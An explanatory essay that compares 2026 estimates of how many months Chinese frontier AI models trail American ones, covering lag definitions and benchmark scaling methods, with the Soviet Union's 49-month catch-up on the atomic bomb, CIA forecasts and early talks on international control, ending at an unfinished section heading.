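# How far China trails the United States in frontier AI, compared with the four-year Soviet catch-up on the atomic bomb

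## What it means to be months behind

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Chinese developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also trail American ones, and since 2023 analysts, companies and governments have tried to estimate by how long. Most estimates from 2026 fall between four and nine months.

In May, the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), put the lag at about eight months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates four to seven months for skill at cyberattacks alone. In November, Ahmed (2026) gave nine months as the upper end in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day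 after a strong Chinese release in July, is an outlier. Some of this spread is real disagreement about how good the models are, but a good deal of it comes from people measuring different things and calling all of them "the gap".

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous blogger, compares models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with those from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. CAISI noted the growing number of companies at the Chinese frontier when it tested a Moonshot model in November 2025. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run the trained parameters, while the leading American models are closed and available only through the developer's own service. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI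 progress, points out that the Chinese–American gap therefore looks much like the gap between open and closed models. Several estimates use the open–closed gap as a proxy for the national one. This mostly works, but from May 2026 until mid-July it would have left out the best Chinese model by Epoch AI's scores, Qwen3.7-Max, because Alibaba kept its weights private.

### Three lags from two curves

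Even with a perfect test of ability, there would be at least three reasonable ways to measure the lag between the leader's progress curve and the follower's.

The *backward-looking lag* is how long ago the leader first had the follower's current capability. The *forward-looking lag* is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability. Forecasting it requires guesses about computing power, talent and how much AI itself speeds up the work, which is why, as scaling01 notes, people who speak of "the gap" usually mean the backward-looking lag. The *milestone lag* is the time between the leader's first achievement of a named result and the follower's.

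In an invented example, the leader scores 100 points in January of year 1 and gains 2 points a month. The follower starts at 94 and gains 1.5 a month. A year later the leader has 124 points and the follower has 112. The named result is passing an exam that requires 106 points.

| Lag | Score | Leader reaches it | Follower reaches it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | 106 | April, year 1 | September, year 1 | 5 |
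| Backward-looking | 112 | July, year 1 | January, year 2 | 6 |
| Forward-looking | 124 | January, year 2 | September, year 2 (forecast) | 8 |

All three figures are correct, and the data behind them are undisputed. They differ because each measures the horizontal distance between the same two curves at a different height. The leader is pulling away, so the lag is longer at higher points on the curves. If the follower were moving faster than the leader, the lag would be shorter at higher points. The three figures would match only if the follower retraced the leader's path at the same pace.

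The Soviet Union's 49-month lag on the atomic bomb is a milestone lag, which is fixed once both sides have reached the milestone. AI has milestone lags too. According to Epoch AI, a Chinese model first surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. But most of the 2026 estimates are backward-looking. A backward-looking lag grows by one day each day until the follower releases a better model, then drops. Analysts often publish just after a big Chinese release, when the lag is at its lowest, so their figures from those weeks will tend to be below the average over a year.

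### Where the points come from

No perfect test exists. What exists is benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which testers score models, and they vary widely in difficulty. Old ones become too easy, new ones appear, and few models have taken all of them. To get one scale out of this, both CAISI and Epoch AI use item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for examinations. The models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the exam questions. In the version that CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) sets out, each model has one ability, each task has one difficulty, and

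probability of success = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, nearly always when its ability is much higher, and almost never when it is much lower. Neither abilities nor difficulties are known beforehand, so a computer estimates them together by finding the values that best reproduce the table of which models solved which tasks. A task is rated hard if only strong models solve it, and solving hard tasks raises a model's estimated ability.

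In the formula, the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) equal e^(ability − difficulty), so a given advantage in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points mean ten times the odds, as in chess ratings. One unit of ability in the formula is then about 174 points. If a model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points better has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it 91% of the time. On a task that the weaker model solves 10% of the time, the better one succeeds about 53% of the time. If the weaker model succeeds 99% of the time, the better one succeeds 99.9% of the time, a difference few benchmarks could detect.

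The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's scale of the same general kind. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it adds a slope for each benchmark, so that the expected score is σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. ECI points and CAISI points are different units, so subtracting one from the other gives a meaningless result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, explains that the model uses no information about time or computing power. A gap in months can be estimated only afterwards, by plotting the scores against dates.

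How far to trust a single ability number is an open question. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from human test data. One difference is sample size, since CAISI's fit rests on 35 models, while a national examination has many thousands of candidates. Models are also better at some things than at others. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to be level overall with an American model from the previous December, but level in cyber skills with one from February. That is a lag of six months overall and four in cyber skills. Within cyber skills alone, AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short, specific tasks and almost seven on long simulated attacks. AISI treats the longer figure as the weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks.

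### Why three percent is not a length of time

Many reports state the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), for example, puts the best Chinese models within "around 3 percent" of their American rivals. Such a figure may be accurate, but readers can learn very little from it about how many months China trails.

Benchmarks can understate the gap between two models when both score near the maximum. In CAISI's May results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on each of three mathematics benchmarks, because both models solved nearly every problem. But DeepSeek was 460 points behind on the combined score for all the tests, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

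Even away from the ceiling, a percentage point doesn't represent a fixed amount of improvement. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that are equally difficult but have different slopes. A model whose ECI score rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same improvement would be reported as 20 points or 47 points, depending on the benchmark.

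*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does the reverse calculation, estimating ability from score. In its toy model, a score of 50% on a very hard mathematics benchmark determines an AI model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4. At the recent pace of progress, those errors equal about three weeks and more than three months. The post advises great caution about the exact curves, but the estimate is surely less precise at 95% than at 50%.

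Converting a gap in points into months requires the pace of improvement, which has changed. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. Non-reasoning models had gained 6 a year. A gap of 7 points is therefore six months at the newer rate and 14 months at the older one. If the leader sped up, a follower could halve its lag in months while staying the same number of points behind. Leaderboard rank is even less useful, because it doesn't show when the leader reached the level of the model now in third place.

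### Between two releases, or along a line

Once abilities are on a common scale, the next step is to find the date when the leader was at the follower's current level. This is hard because companies release models every few weeks or months, so the leader's score rises in steps, and the two countries' scores don't match exactly.

One solution is to bracket the follower's model between the nearest releases below and above it. scaling01 did this for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out on July 16, 2026 and whose estimated ECI lay between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from February 5 and GPT-5.4 Pro from March 5. The lag is 5.3 months counting from the weaker model and 4.4 months counting from the stronger. The first figure may be too long and the second too short, because OpenAI may have reached Kimi K3's level between the two releases. The bracket is fairly robust, since Epoch AI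 later scored Kimi K3 nearly two points higher than scaling01 had estimated, and it still fell between the same two models.

The alternative is to fit a straight line through each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. For the same model on the same index, scaling01 got 6.1 months this way. CAISI also fits such lines, starting with OpenAI's first reasoning models and using only models that beat every earlier one from the same country. The lines reduce the effect of chance in release dates and show whether the gap is widening or closing. But they depend on the starting point and shape the analyst chooses, and they take time to reflect a real break in the trend. scaling01, who prefers this method, concedes that it could be unfair to Kimi K3 because of that delay. Lines are probably the better guide to how much time a lead gives a government, because a single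 release can make a country look stronger or weaker than it is.

Extending scaling01's trend lines gives a forecast that Chinese developers will reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch in April 2026, with a 90% range of roughly nine to 14 months. scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap, though strictly it is a milestone lag whose second date is a prediction. When the article appeared in mid-July, that date was a little under eight months away.

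The measured lag also depends on when a follower counts as having caught up, because every score has a margin of error. Epoch AI compared open with closed models for January to May 2026 by recalculating the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It treated an open model as having plausibly caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, which gave an average lag of four months. The lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher. The average score gap over the same period was 8 points, or nearly seven months at 14 points a year, which is closer to the stricter rule's result. The more lenient rule is a legitimate choice, but readers who see only "four months" cannot tell that the stricter rule would have added two months.

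### Release dates and internal dates

All of these calculations start from the day a model became public, but the company had it before then. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch on April 7, though this may not have been the same version. Epoch AI's table shows a longer, slightly different gap for OpenAI's o3, between its publication in December 2024 and its release in April 2025. Using the earlier date adds nearly four months to any lag measured from o3, which is about as long as the entire lag in the lower estimates for 2026.

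The dates for the bomb are those of tests, not announcements, so the nearest equivalent in AI would be the day a model first worked inside the company, which outsiders seldom learn. Epoch AI warns that its estimates may understate the gap between open and closed models, partly because leading closed developers do not always release their best work, for reasons of safety, commerce or competition. Chinese companies also hold finished models for a while, and if both sides waited equally long, the delays would cancel out. scaling01 suspects that American companies wait longer, and guesses that their more thorough safety testing could add another month to the true lag.

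## 1945–1949: the Soviet bomb and the American forecasts of it

The 49 months between the first American and first Soviet atomic tests measure the lag at only the last step of a long industrial project. Each country had to find uranium, start a chain reaction in it, build a far larger reactor to make plutonium, extract the plutonium and design a bomb around it. Most of these steps have known dates in both countries, and the lags at each step show when the Soviet Union fell behind and whether it was gaining. In 1944, American officials began forecasting when the Soviet Union would complete this process. Scientists' early guesses were close, but the intelligence estimates of 1946 to 1949 were poor, even though they drew on informants' reports and shipping manifests.

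### A small laboratory and a large decree

Soviet physicists knew early that a bomb might be possible. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that an explosive chain reaction would need only about 10 kilograms of material, but the German invasion of June 1941 kept their paper out of print. The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), describes their work in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

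The invasion stopped nearly all of this research. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London sent Moscow a British government committee's report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Nobody in Moscow acted on it for almost a year. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the information. On September 28, 1942, Stalin signed a directive to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. The physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge and soon had an institute in Moscow, Laboratory No. 2.

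The institute still had only 50 scientists at the end of 1943 and about 100 a year later, according to Cochran and Norris's *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* (1993). In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking for another 400 people, including support staff, while the American Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000. Soviet leaders thus had good evidence that a bomb was feasible almost four years before they gave the work any priority.

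Soviet leaders made the bomb a priority only after Hiroshima. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin signed a decree that set up a Special Committee under Beria and a directorate to build and run the plants. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense, though the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people. Holloway cites Soviet figures that more than 600,000 people were working on the project in 1951, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Prisoners from the labor camps, which Beria also ran, did much of the construction.

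### From ore to explosion

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain the explosive chain reaction a bomb needs. One way to make a bomb is to separate out the uranium-235, which can sustain one but makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. The other is to put natural uranium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. The Soviet Union tried both, as the United States had, but its enrichment plants delivered no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that the first Soviet bomb would have used uranium instead of plutonium if the plants had worked sooner.

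Both methods start with uranium ore, and in August 1945 Soviet planners did not know where they would get it. The Manhattan Project had a stock from the Belgian Congo. The Soviet Union knew of undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and a mine in Czechoslovakia that would not yield much. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, had gone to Germany in May and found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. According to Khariton, Kurchatov thought the find saved a year on the first reactor. Prospectors did not learn the size of the deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in the Soviet zone of Germany, until 1946.

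The ore then had to be refined into very pure metal. Nikolaus Riehl, a German uranium specialist who went to the Soviet Union in 1945, was a key figure at the plant that did this, in Elektrostal near Moscow. He worked on the part of the program that was weakest in 1945, and in 1949 the Soviet government gave him its highest honor. Cochran and Norris rate the contribution of German scientists as extremely limited, and Khariton called it subsidiary, which is probably fair for the design of the bomb but less so for Riehl's work.

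Kurchatov's team built the first Soviet reactor, F-1, as an experiment, stacking uranium and graphite in a pile at Laboratory No. 2. Graphite slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235, so in a large enough pile each fission sets off at least one more. Both materials had to be very pure because impurities absorb neutrons and can stop the reaction. F-1 started on December 25, 1946. It proved that the reaction worked and let the team test materials, but its power was far too low to make plutonium for a bomb.

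That took a production reactor, which applied the same idea on an industrial scale and added cooling. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov 2011) describes the first one, Reactor A, at a secret site near Chelyabinsk in the Urals. Its 1,050-ton graphite block had 1,149 vertical channels. Operators loaded nearly all of them with natural uranium, 120 to 130 tons in total, and pumped cooling water past the fuel. The chain reaction began on June 10, 1948, and the reactor reached its full power of 100 megawatts 12 days later. At that power it made about 0.1 kilograms of plutonium a day. The Nagasaki bomb contained roughly 6 kilograms, so making enough for one bomb took about two months.

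Reactor A seldom ran that smoothly. The aluminum linings of the channels corroded, the uranium rods swelled, and water leaked into the graphite. After each leak the operators stopped the reactor for up to ten hours to dry it out. By January 1949 leaks were so frequent that they shut the reactor down, replaced every lining, and restarted it on March 26. Holloway recalls that it was closed for a year, but by Diakov's dates the closure lasted less than three months, and the reactor could not have made 19 kilograms of plutonium in 1949 if it had been idle for most of the year.

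Extracting the plutonium was slow too. Each ton of spent fuel held only about 0.1 kilograms of it. The fuel stayed in the reactor for about 100 days, then cooled in a pool for another 30 to 40 days before chemists could process it. Cochran and Norris date the start of the chemical plant to December 1948, and Diakov dates the first plutonium metal to April 16, 1949.

Finally, the Soviets needed a way to detonate the plutonium. In a simple bomb, a gun fires one piece of uranium-235 into another. This doesn't work with plutonium from a reactor, which gives off so many stray neutrons that the chain reaction starts before the pieces have fully come together, and the bomb explodes only weakly. An *implosion* bomb surrounds a ball of plutonium with explosives, shaped so that the shock wave squeezes it from all sides at once. Khariton's team worked on this design from 1946 at a closed laboratory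 in the town of Sarov. They tested the finished device on a tower near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan at 7 a.m. on August 29, 1949. Its yield was about 20 kilotons, similar to that of the American bombs of 1945.

Few people in the United States had expected the Soviet bomb so soon, but it was late by the Soviet plan. Kurchatov had first promised bombs for 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin that the project could not meet that date.

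### When the Soviet Union fell behind

The table compares the two programs step by step. The first two rows are less certain than the others because governments commit to big projects gradually, and historians can disagree about which document marks the start.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader approves research on a bomb | October 1941 | September 28, 1942 | under 12 |
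| Full-scale program begins | August 13, 1942 | August 20, 1945 | 36 |
| First reactor | December 2, 1942 | December 25, 1946 | 49 |
| First production reactor | September 26, 1944 | June 10, 1948 | 44½ |
| First test | July 16, 1945 | August 29, 1949 | 49 |

The Soviet Union began its research less than a year after the United States. Most of the four-year lag built up during the war, when Kurchatov had a hundred scientists and very little uranium. From the first reactor onward, the lag stayed near four years.

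The Soviet Union took 32 months to get from its first chain reaction in 1946 to its first test, almost the same as the 31½ months the United States had taken. Relative to the American program, it gained about four months between the first reactor and the production reactor, then lost about five between the production reactor and the test. The leaks at Reactor A are an obvious possible cause of the loss. But the reactor had already made 16.5 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 1948, enough in theory for two bombs, so the late start of the chemical plant may have mattered more.

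The dip to 44½ months also depends on what counts as a working reactor. The Nuclear Museum's history of the Soviet program says Reactor A first ran satisfactorily in the fall of 1948, which would bring the lag back to about 48 months. That date is generous to the Soviet reactor, which broke down again that winter. The comparison also ignores the American reactor's trouble in its first weeks.

Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, reviewed Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books in 1995. He noted that the Soviet crash program took four years and thought the Manhattan Project had taken about as long. The dates in the table show 35 months for the American project and 48 for the Soviet one. Most of the extra year came before the first Soviet reactor started, while Kurchatov was waiting for uranium and graphite. The United States had started its first reactor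 less than four months after setting up the Manhattan Project, because physicists had been preparing it for years.

### What the spies saved

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, arrived at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in August 1944. By June 1945 he had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He had also told them about plutonium's stray neutrons, which Kurchatov's scientists could not discover themselves because they had no plutonium to measure. This information was probably very useful. Los Alamos had worked on a plutonium gun for more than a year before giving it up in July 1944 because of these neutrons, and the Soviet program avoided that mistake.

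Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, also passed on information about implosion. His name became public only in the mid-1990s, after the US government released Soviet cables that its codebreakers had read in the 1940s. In 1993, Cochran and Norris knew only of an alleged second spy called "Perseus" and suspected Russian intelligence veterans of spreading disinformation about him. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes had identified another spy, Oscar Seborer, but were still waiting for files that would show exactly what he had worked on.

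The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the Nagasaki design. Khariton kept this from most of his staff and confirmed it publicly only in the 1990s, which shocked some who had worked on the bomb. He and Kurchatov were under pressure to finish quickly, and a design that had already exploded was the safest choice. The team still had to check everything in Fuchs's account for itself, Peierls explains, because nobody could be sure it was reliable.

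Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate for a Soviet bomb without intelligence about the American one. William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, cites Holloway and puts the time saved by spying at "a year or two" (Burr 2009). Both estimates come from Holloway, but they do not quite match. A saving of two years would put the bomb in August 1951, while "1951 or 1952" could mean a saving of more than three years. Together, they imply that the lag without spies would have been between five and seven and a half years.

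Holloway's range seems reasonable. Fuchs helped with the bomb's design, but most of the time between 1945 and 1949 went into mining, reactors and chemistry. Kurchatov's team finished its preparations for the test only a few months after the first plutonium metal appeared, so even a perfect design in 1947 could not have been used until there was enough plutonium. On the other hand, without Fuchs the scientists might have learned about the stray neutrons only after Reactor A had produced plutonium to measure, and would then have started on implosion late. The Soviet Union's September 1951 test of a bomb of its own design provides a rough check on the estimate. According to Khariton, that bomb was much lighter than the copy of the American one and more than twice as powerful. Its designers had the experience of building the copy, so a first bomb without any help would probably have come later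 than 1951.

Public information also helped the Soviet program. In August 1945 the US government published an official history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. It left out implosion, but it described the methods of making plutonium and enriching uranium, so a reader could see which ones had succeeded. Peierls thinks it helped Soviet scientists choose among the possible approaches. Anyone could read it, whereas Kurchatov had to hide the stolen papers from most of his colleagues and pass off their contents as his own hunches. Holloway's dates for a Soviet bomb without espionage still include the help of the Smyth Report and of Hiroshima, which had shown everyone that a bomb would work.

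### The forecasts, good and bad

On September 30, 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, wrote to Secretary of War Henry Stimson that they thought a country with good scientific and technical resources could reach the American position of that day in three or four years. Read literally, the forecast was almost exactly right. The first American production reactor had started four days before the letter, and the first Soviet one started three years and eight months after it.

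James Franck and six other scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory gave a similar figure in June 1945, in a report that argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level if the United States kept working hard. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

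General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said in 1945 that the Soviet Union might take as much as 20 years to build a bomb. He thought little of Soviet industry and believed that uranium was scarce and mostly under American control. Holloway recalls him claiming in December 1945 that the United States controlled some 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. Peierls remembers that many soldiers and politicians thought Soviet science was backward, while many scientists knew better because they had met Soviet colleagues before the purges of the late 1930s cut off contact.

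From 1946, the Office of Reports and Estimates made the forecasts. It became part of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) when Congress created the agency in 1947. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), an article by a CIA historian, covers these forecasts in order. The table adds one British estimate that Steury mentions and a July 1949 joint estimate by several US agencies, which is among Burr's documents.

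| Date of forecast | Source | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 31, 1946 | CIA's predecessor | 1950 | 1950 to 1953 |
| June 1, 1947 | CIA's predecessor | January 1950 | none given |
| December 15, 1947 | CIA | 1951 | none given, but probably not before 1953 |
| July 6, 1948 | CIA | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| July 23, 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | none given | January 1951 |
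| July 13, 1949 | US agencies jointly | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | CIA | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

All of these dates were too late. The CIA's last forecast before the test, issued five days earlier on August 24, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, nearly four years away. Steury remarks that the estimates became more precise and less accurate as the analysts worked on them. On September 20, three weeks after the explosion, CIA analysts issued another paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Burr found this paper, though Steury treats the August 24 forecast as the last of its kind.

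The size of the CIA's error depends on whether one uses its earliest date for a Soviet test or its most probable date. In October 1949 the agency's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that it had been wrong by only a few months. He was counting from the earliest date, mid-1950, which was ten months late. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the most probable date, which was 46 months late. McMahon's date is the better measure, because Hillenkoetter himself had told President Truman in a July 1948 memorandum that a test by mid-1950 was only remotely possible. An official who read that memorandum would have planned for an American monopoly of about eight years, twice as long as it lasted.

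### Why the CIA was so far out

The CIA's failure to account for Soviet espionage explains only part of its error. Its analysts did not believe that the Soviet Union had gained anything from its agents in the Manhattan Project. Steury cites a July 1950 CIA report that still expressed this view, five months after British police had arrested Fuchs. But Holloway estimates that without spies, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952, still before the CIA's most probable date.

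The analysts made a bigger mistake about uranium. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union. The United States and Britain had bought up supplies elsewhere and restricted exports of equipment that might help process it. The ore available to the United States could be more than half uranium, while Soviet miners often had to work with ore of 1 or 2 percent. These facts were correct, but the analysts failed to see how much poor ore a government could mine if it was willing to put hundreds of thousands of people to work on it. By 1946, Steury writes, Soviet miners were already using deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence knew nothing about. Holloway gives the mines in Eastern Europe the larger role in the early years.

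The CIA had evidence that the surveys were misleading. Making uranium metal from ore takes very pure calcium, and in December 1946 an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun producing it for shipment to the Soviet Union. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. In mid-1947 an informant supplied papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for Riehl's plant at Elektrostal, and the CIA later analyzed samples and found the calcium suitable for making uranium.

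From these calcium shipments, the analysts calculated that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and in June 1947 they inferred that it was building two large plutonium reactors. But they estimated that the Soviets had too little ore for such a program, so they concluded that it must be going badly. They trusted the ore estimate even though it came from old surveys of a country that had barely looked for uranium, while the evidence from the calcium was recent, well documented and hard to explain in any other way.

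Even those figures should not have ruled out an early bomb. The analysts estimated that the Soviet Union already had 514 tons of uranium oxide, enough for more than 400 tons of metal. Reactor A needed at most 130 tons of metal to start. At Diakov's yield of 0.1 kilograms of plutonium per ton of fuel, about 60 tons of spent fuel contained enough plutonium for one bomb. Processing losses would have raised these amounts, but uranium scarcity still affected the number of bombs the Soviet Union could make much more than the date of the first. When the CIA learned in the summer of 1948 that Soviet reserves were larger than it had thought, it raised its estimate of how fast the stockpile could grow but did not change its estimated date for the first bomb.

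The British committee also based its forecast mainly on a shortage of uranium, but its date was January 1951, two and a half years before the CIA's most probable date in 1953. The shortage alone therefore does not explain the CIA's date. Steury suggests that the Americans' faith in export controls probably made their forecast later.

He also blames the habit of using the American program as a timetable for the Soviet one, but the evidence suggests the CIA deserves less blame for this than he gives it. In June 1947 the analysts supposed that the Soviet Union had just reached the stage the United States had reached in December 1942, with a small experimental reactor. At the American pace, they reasoned, it could have one bomb in January 1950 at the very earliest. That was 31 months away, the time the United States had taken to get from its first reactor to its first test. But the Soviet reactor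 F-1 had been running since Christmas 1946. With that starting date, the same calculation gives early August 1949, three weeks before the actual test.

Some of that precision was luck, because the Soviet program was faster than the American one at one stage and slower at the next. Still, the method was sound, and the CIA erred in treating its result as an extreme case. The analysts had assumed that a country with little ore and a ruined economy would be slower than the United States had been. They gave too little weight to the Soviet advantages, which included stolen plans, German specialists, the Smyth Report and the knowledge that a bomb would work.

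The forecasters also had very little information. The Soviet secret police guarded the plants, which lay deep inside the country, and by March 1948 CIA field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out. Some German scientists had visited in 1946 for job interviews and returned with descriptions of the work at Elektrostal, until Soviet security stopped this. Some of the forecasters' technical guesses were wrong too. A reactor like Reactor A can use heavy water instead of graphite to slow neutrons. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes a secret 1951 paper by CIA analysts who knew that the Soviet Union could make heavy water in quantity but did not know that it had chosen graphite for making its plutonium.

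The office that made the forecasts also did not treat the bomb as a priority. None of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to Soviet atomic energy. Its staff were busy with the Berlin blockade and the chance that communists would win an election in Italy. They judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West. Steury thinks they were right, and that this judgment may have made the date of the first Soviet bomb seem less urgent.

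### Dust over the Pacific

The forecasts were poor, but the United States also had a way to detect a Soviet test after it happened. An atomic explosion in the open air throws up radioactive dust, which the wind can carry for thousands of miles. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, told the air force to build a system to detect foreign atomic tests. According to Burr, an interim version was operating routinely only by the spring of 1949, a few months before the first Soviet test.

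On September 3, 1949, a weather plane flew from Misawa in Japan to Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska with paper filters exposed to the air. Technicians at Eielson found radioactivity on the filters with a Geiger counter. This was the detection system's 112th alert. Earthquakes and other natural events had caused the first 111, so the air force sent up more planes for more samples. It also warned the British, who flew special missions north of Scotland and found radioactive dust there. The US Navy, which had been testing rainwater in Alaska and Washington for radioactivity since April, found it too.

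Scientists could then work out what had exploded, and when. Splitting atoms produces dozens of radioactive substances that decay at different known rates, so scientists can date an explosion from their proportions in a sample. After 26 days, for example, about a quarter of the barium-140 is left, but about three-quarters of the zirconium-95. Chemists at Los Alamos and at Tracerlab, a private company, analyzed the dust separately and agreed that it came from recent fission. Los Alamos judged it to be no more than about a month old. A reactor accident would also have released radioactivity, but in a different mixture. The air force's experts concluded that the Soviet Union had tested a plutonium bomb between August 27 and 30.

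Analysts later re-examined recordings of low-frequency sound and found faint signals from the explosion at two stations. From these signals they could fix the time to within ten minutes and the place to within 100 miles. Nobody had noticed the signals at first, so without the filters and the rainwater the test might have gone undetected for some time. None of the methods could have given warning before the test.

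Hillenkoetter told Truman about the radioactivity on September 9, in a carefully worded report that named no definite cause. Burr describes the report in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*. The CIA paper that repeated the mid-1953 forecast came out 11 days after the report, which suggests that its analysts had not heard what their director knew.

Twenty-five days after the test, on September 23, the White House released Truman's (1949) statement, *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R*, without explaining how the government knew. The announcement probably stunned the Soviet leaders, who did not know that the United States had a detection system and had hoped to keep the test secret so that the Americans would not speed up their own work. They responded without acknowledging the test and tried to give the impression that the Soviet Union had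 possessed the bomb since 1947, the delivery date Kurchatov had originally promised.

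## 1945–1949: the attempt at international control of atomic energy

While Kurchatov's team was building reactors, American and Soviet diplomats were arguing over whether any country should have atomic bombs at all. They were seeking what was then called "international control of atomic energy", which meant worldwide rules on uranium, reactors and bombs, and an international body to enforce them. The talks took place at the United Nations (UN), which was less than a year old when they began. They reached a deadlock by the end of 1946, 32 months before the Soviet test, and the diplomats never broke it.

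### A calendar of the talks

The idea of international control predates the bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged both Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project and begin negotiating. Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the period from an AI governance research center, he mainly raised concern that he might be a security risk. Hardly anyone else could work on the problem while the bomb was secret, so serious planning began only after Hiroshima.

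| Date | Event | Months since the first American test |
|---|---|---|
| November 15, 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada call for international control | 4 |
| December 27, 1945 | The Soviet Union agrees to a UN commission | 5 |
| January 24, 1946 | The UN General Assembly creates the Atomic Energy Commission | 6 |
| March 28, 1946 | The US State Department publishes the Acheson–Lilienthal Report | 8 |
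| June 14, 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan | 11 |
| June 19, 1946 | Andrei Gromyko presents the Soviet plan | 11 |
| December 30, 1946 | The Commission backs the American plan by ten votes to none, with two abstentions | 17½ |
| Mid-1948 | A majority of the Commission supports suspending its work | about 35 |
| August 29, 1949 | The Soviet Union tests a bomb | 49 |

The November declaration gave three reasons for international control: the bomb was far more destructive than any earlier weapon, no military defense against it existed, and no country could keep a monopoly on it. The January resolution told the new Commission to propose ways to share basic science, keep atomic energy peaceful, remove atomic weapons from national arsenals, and protect countries that followed the rules from those that broke them. It also said the work should proceed in stages, each of which had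 to succeed before the next began.

At the Moscow conference in December 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes presented the American proposal for international control without its key passages on carrying it out in stages. This upset Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back. The order of the stages later became the main point of dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union.

### A plan to own the uranium

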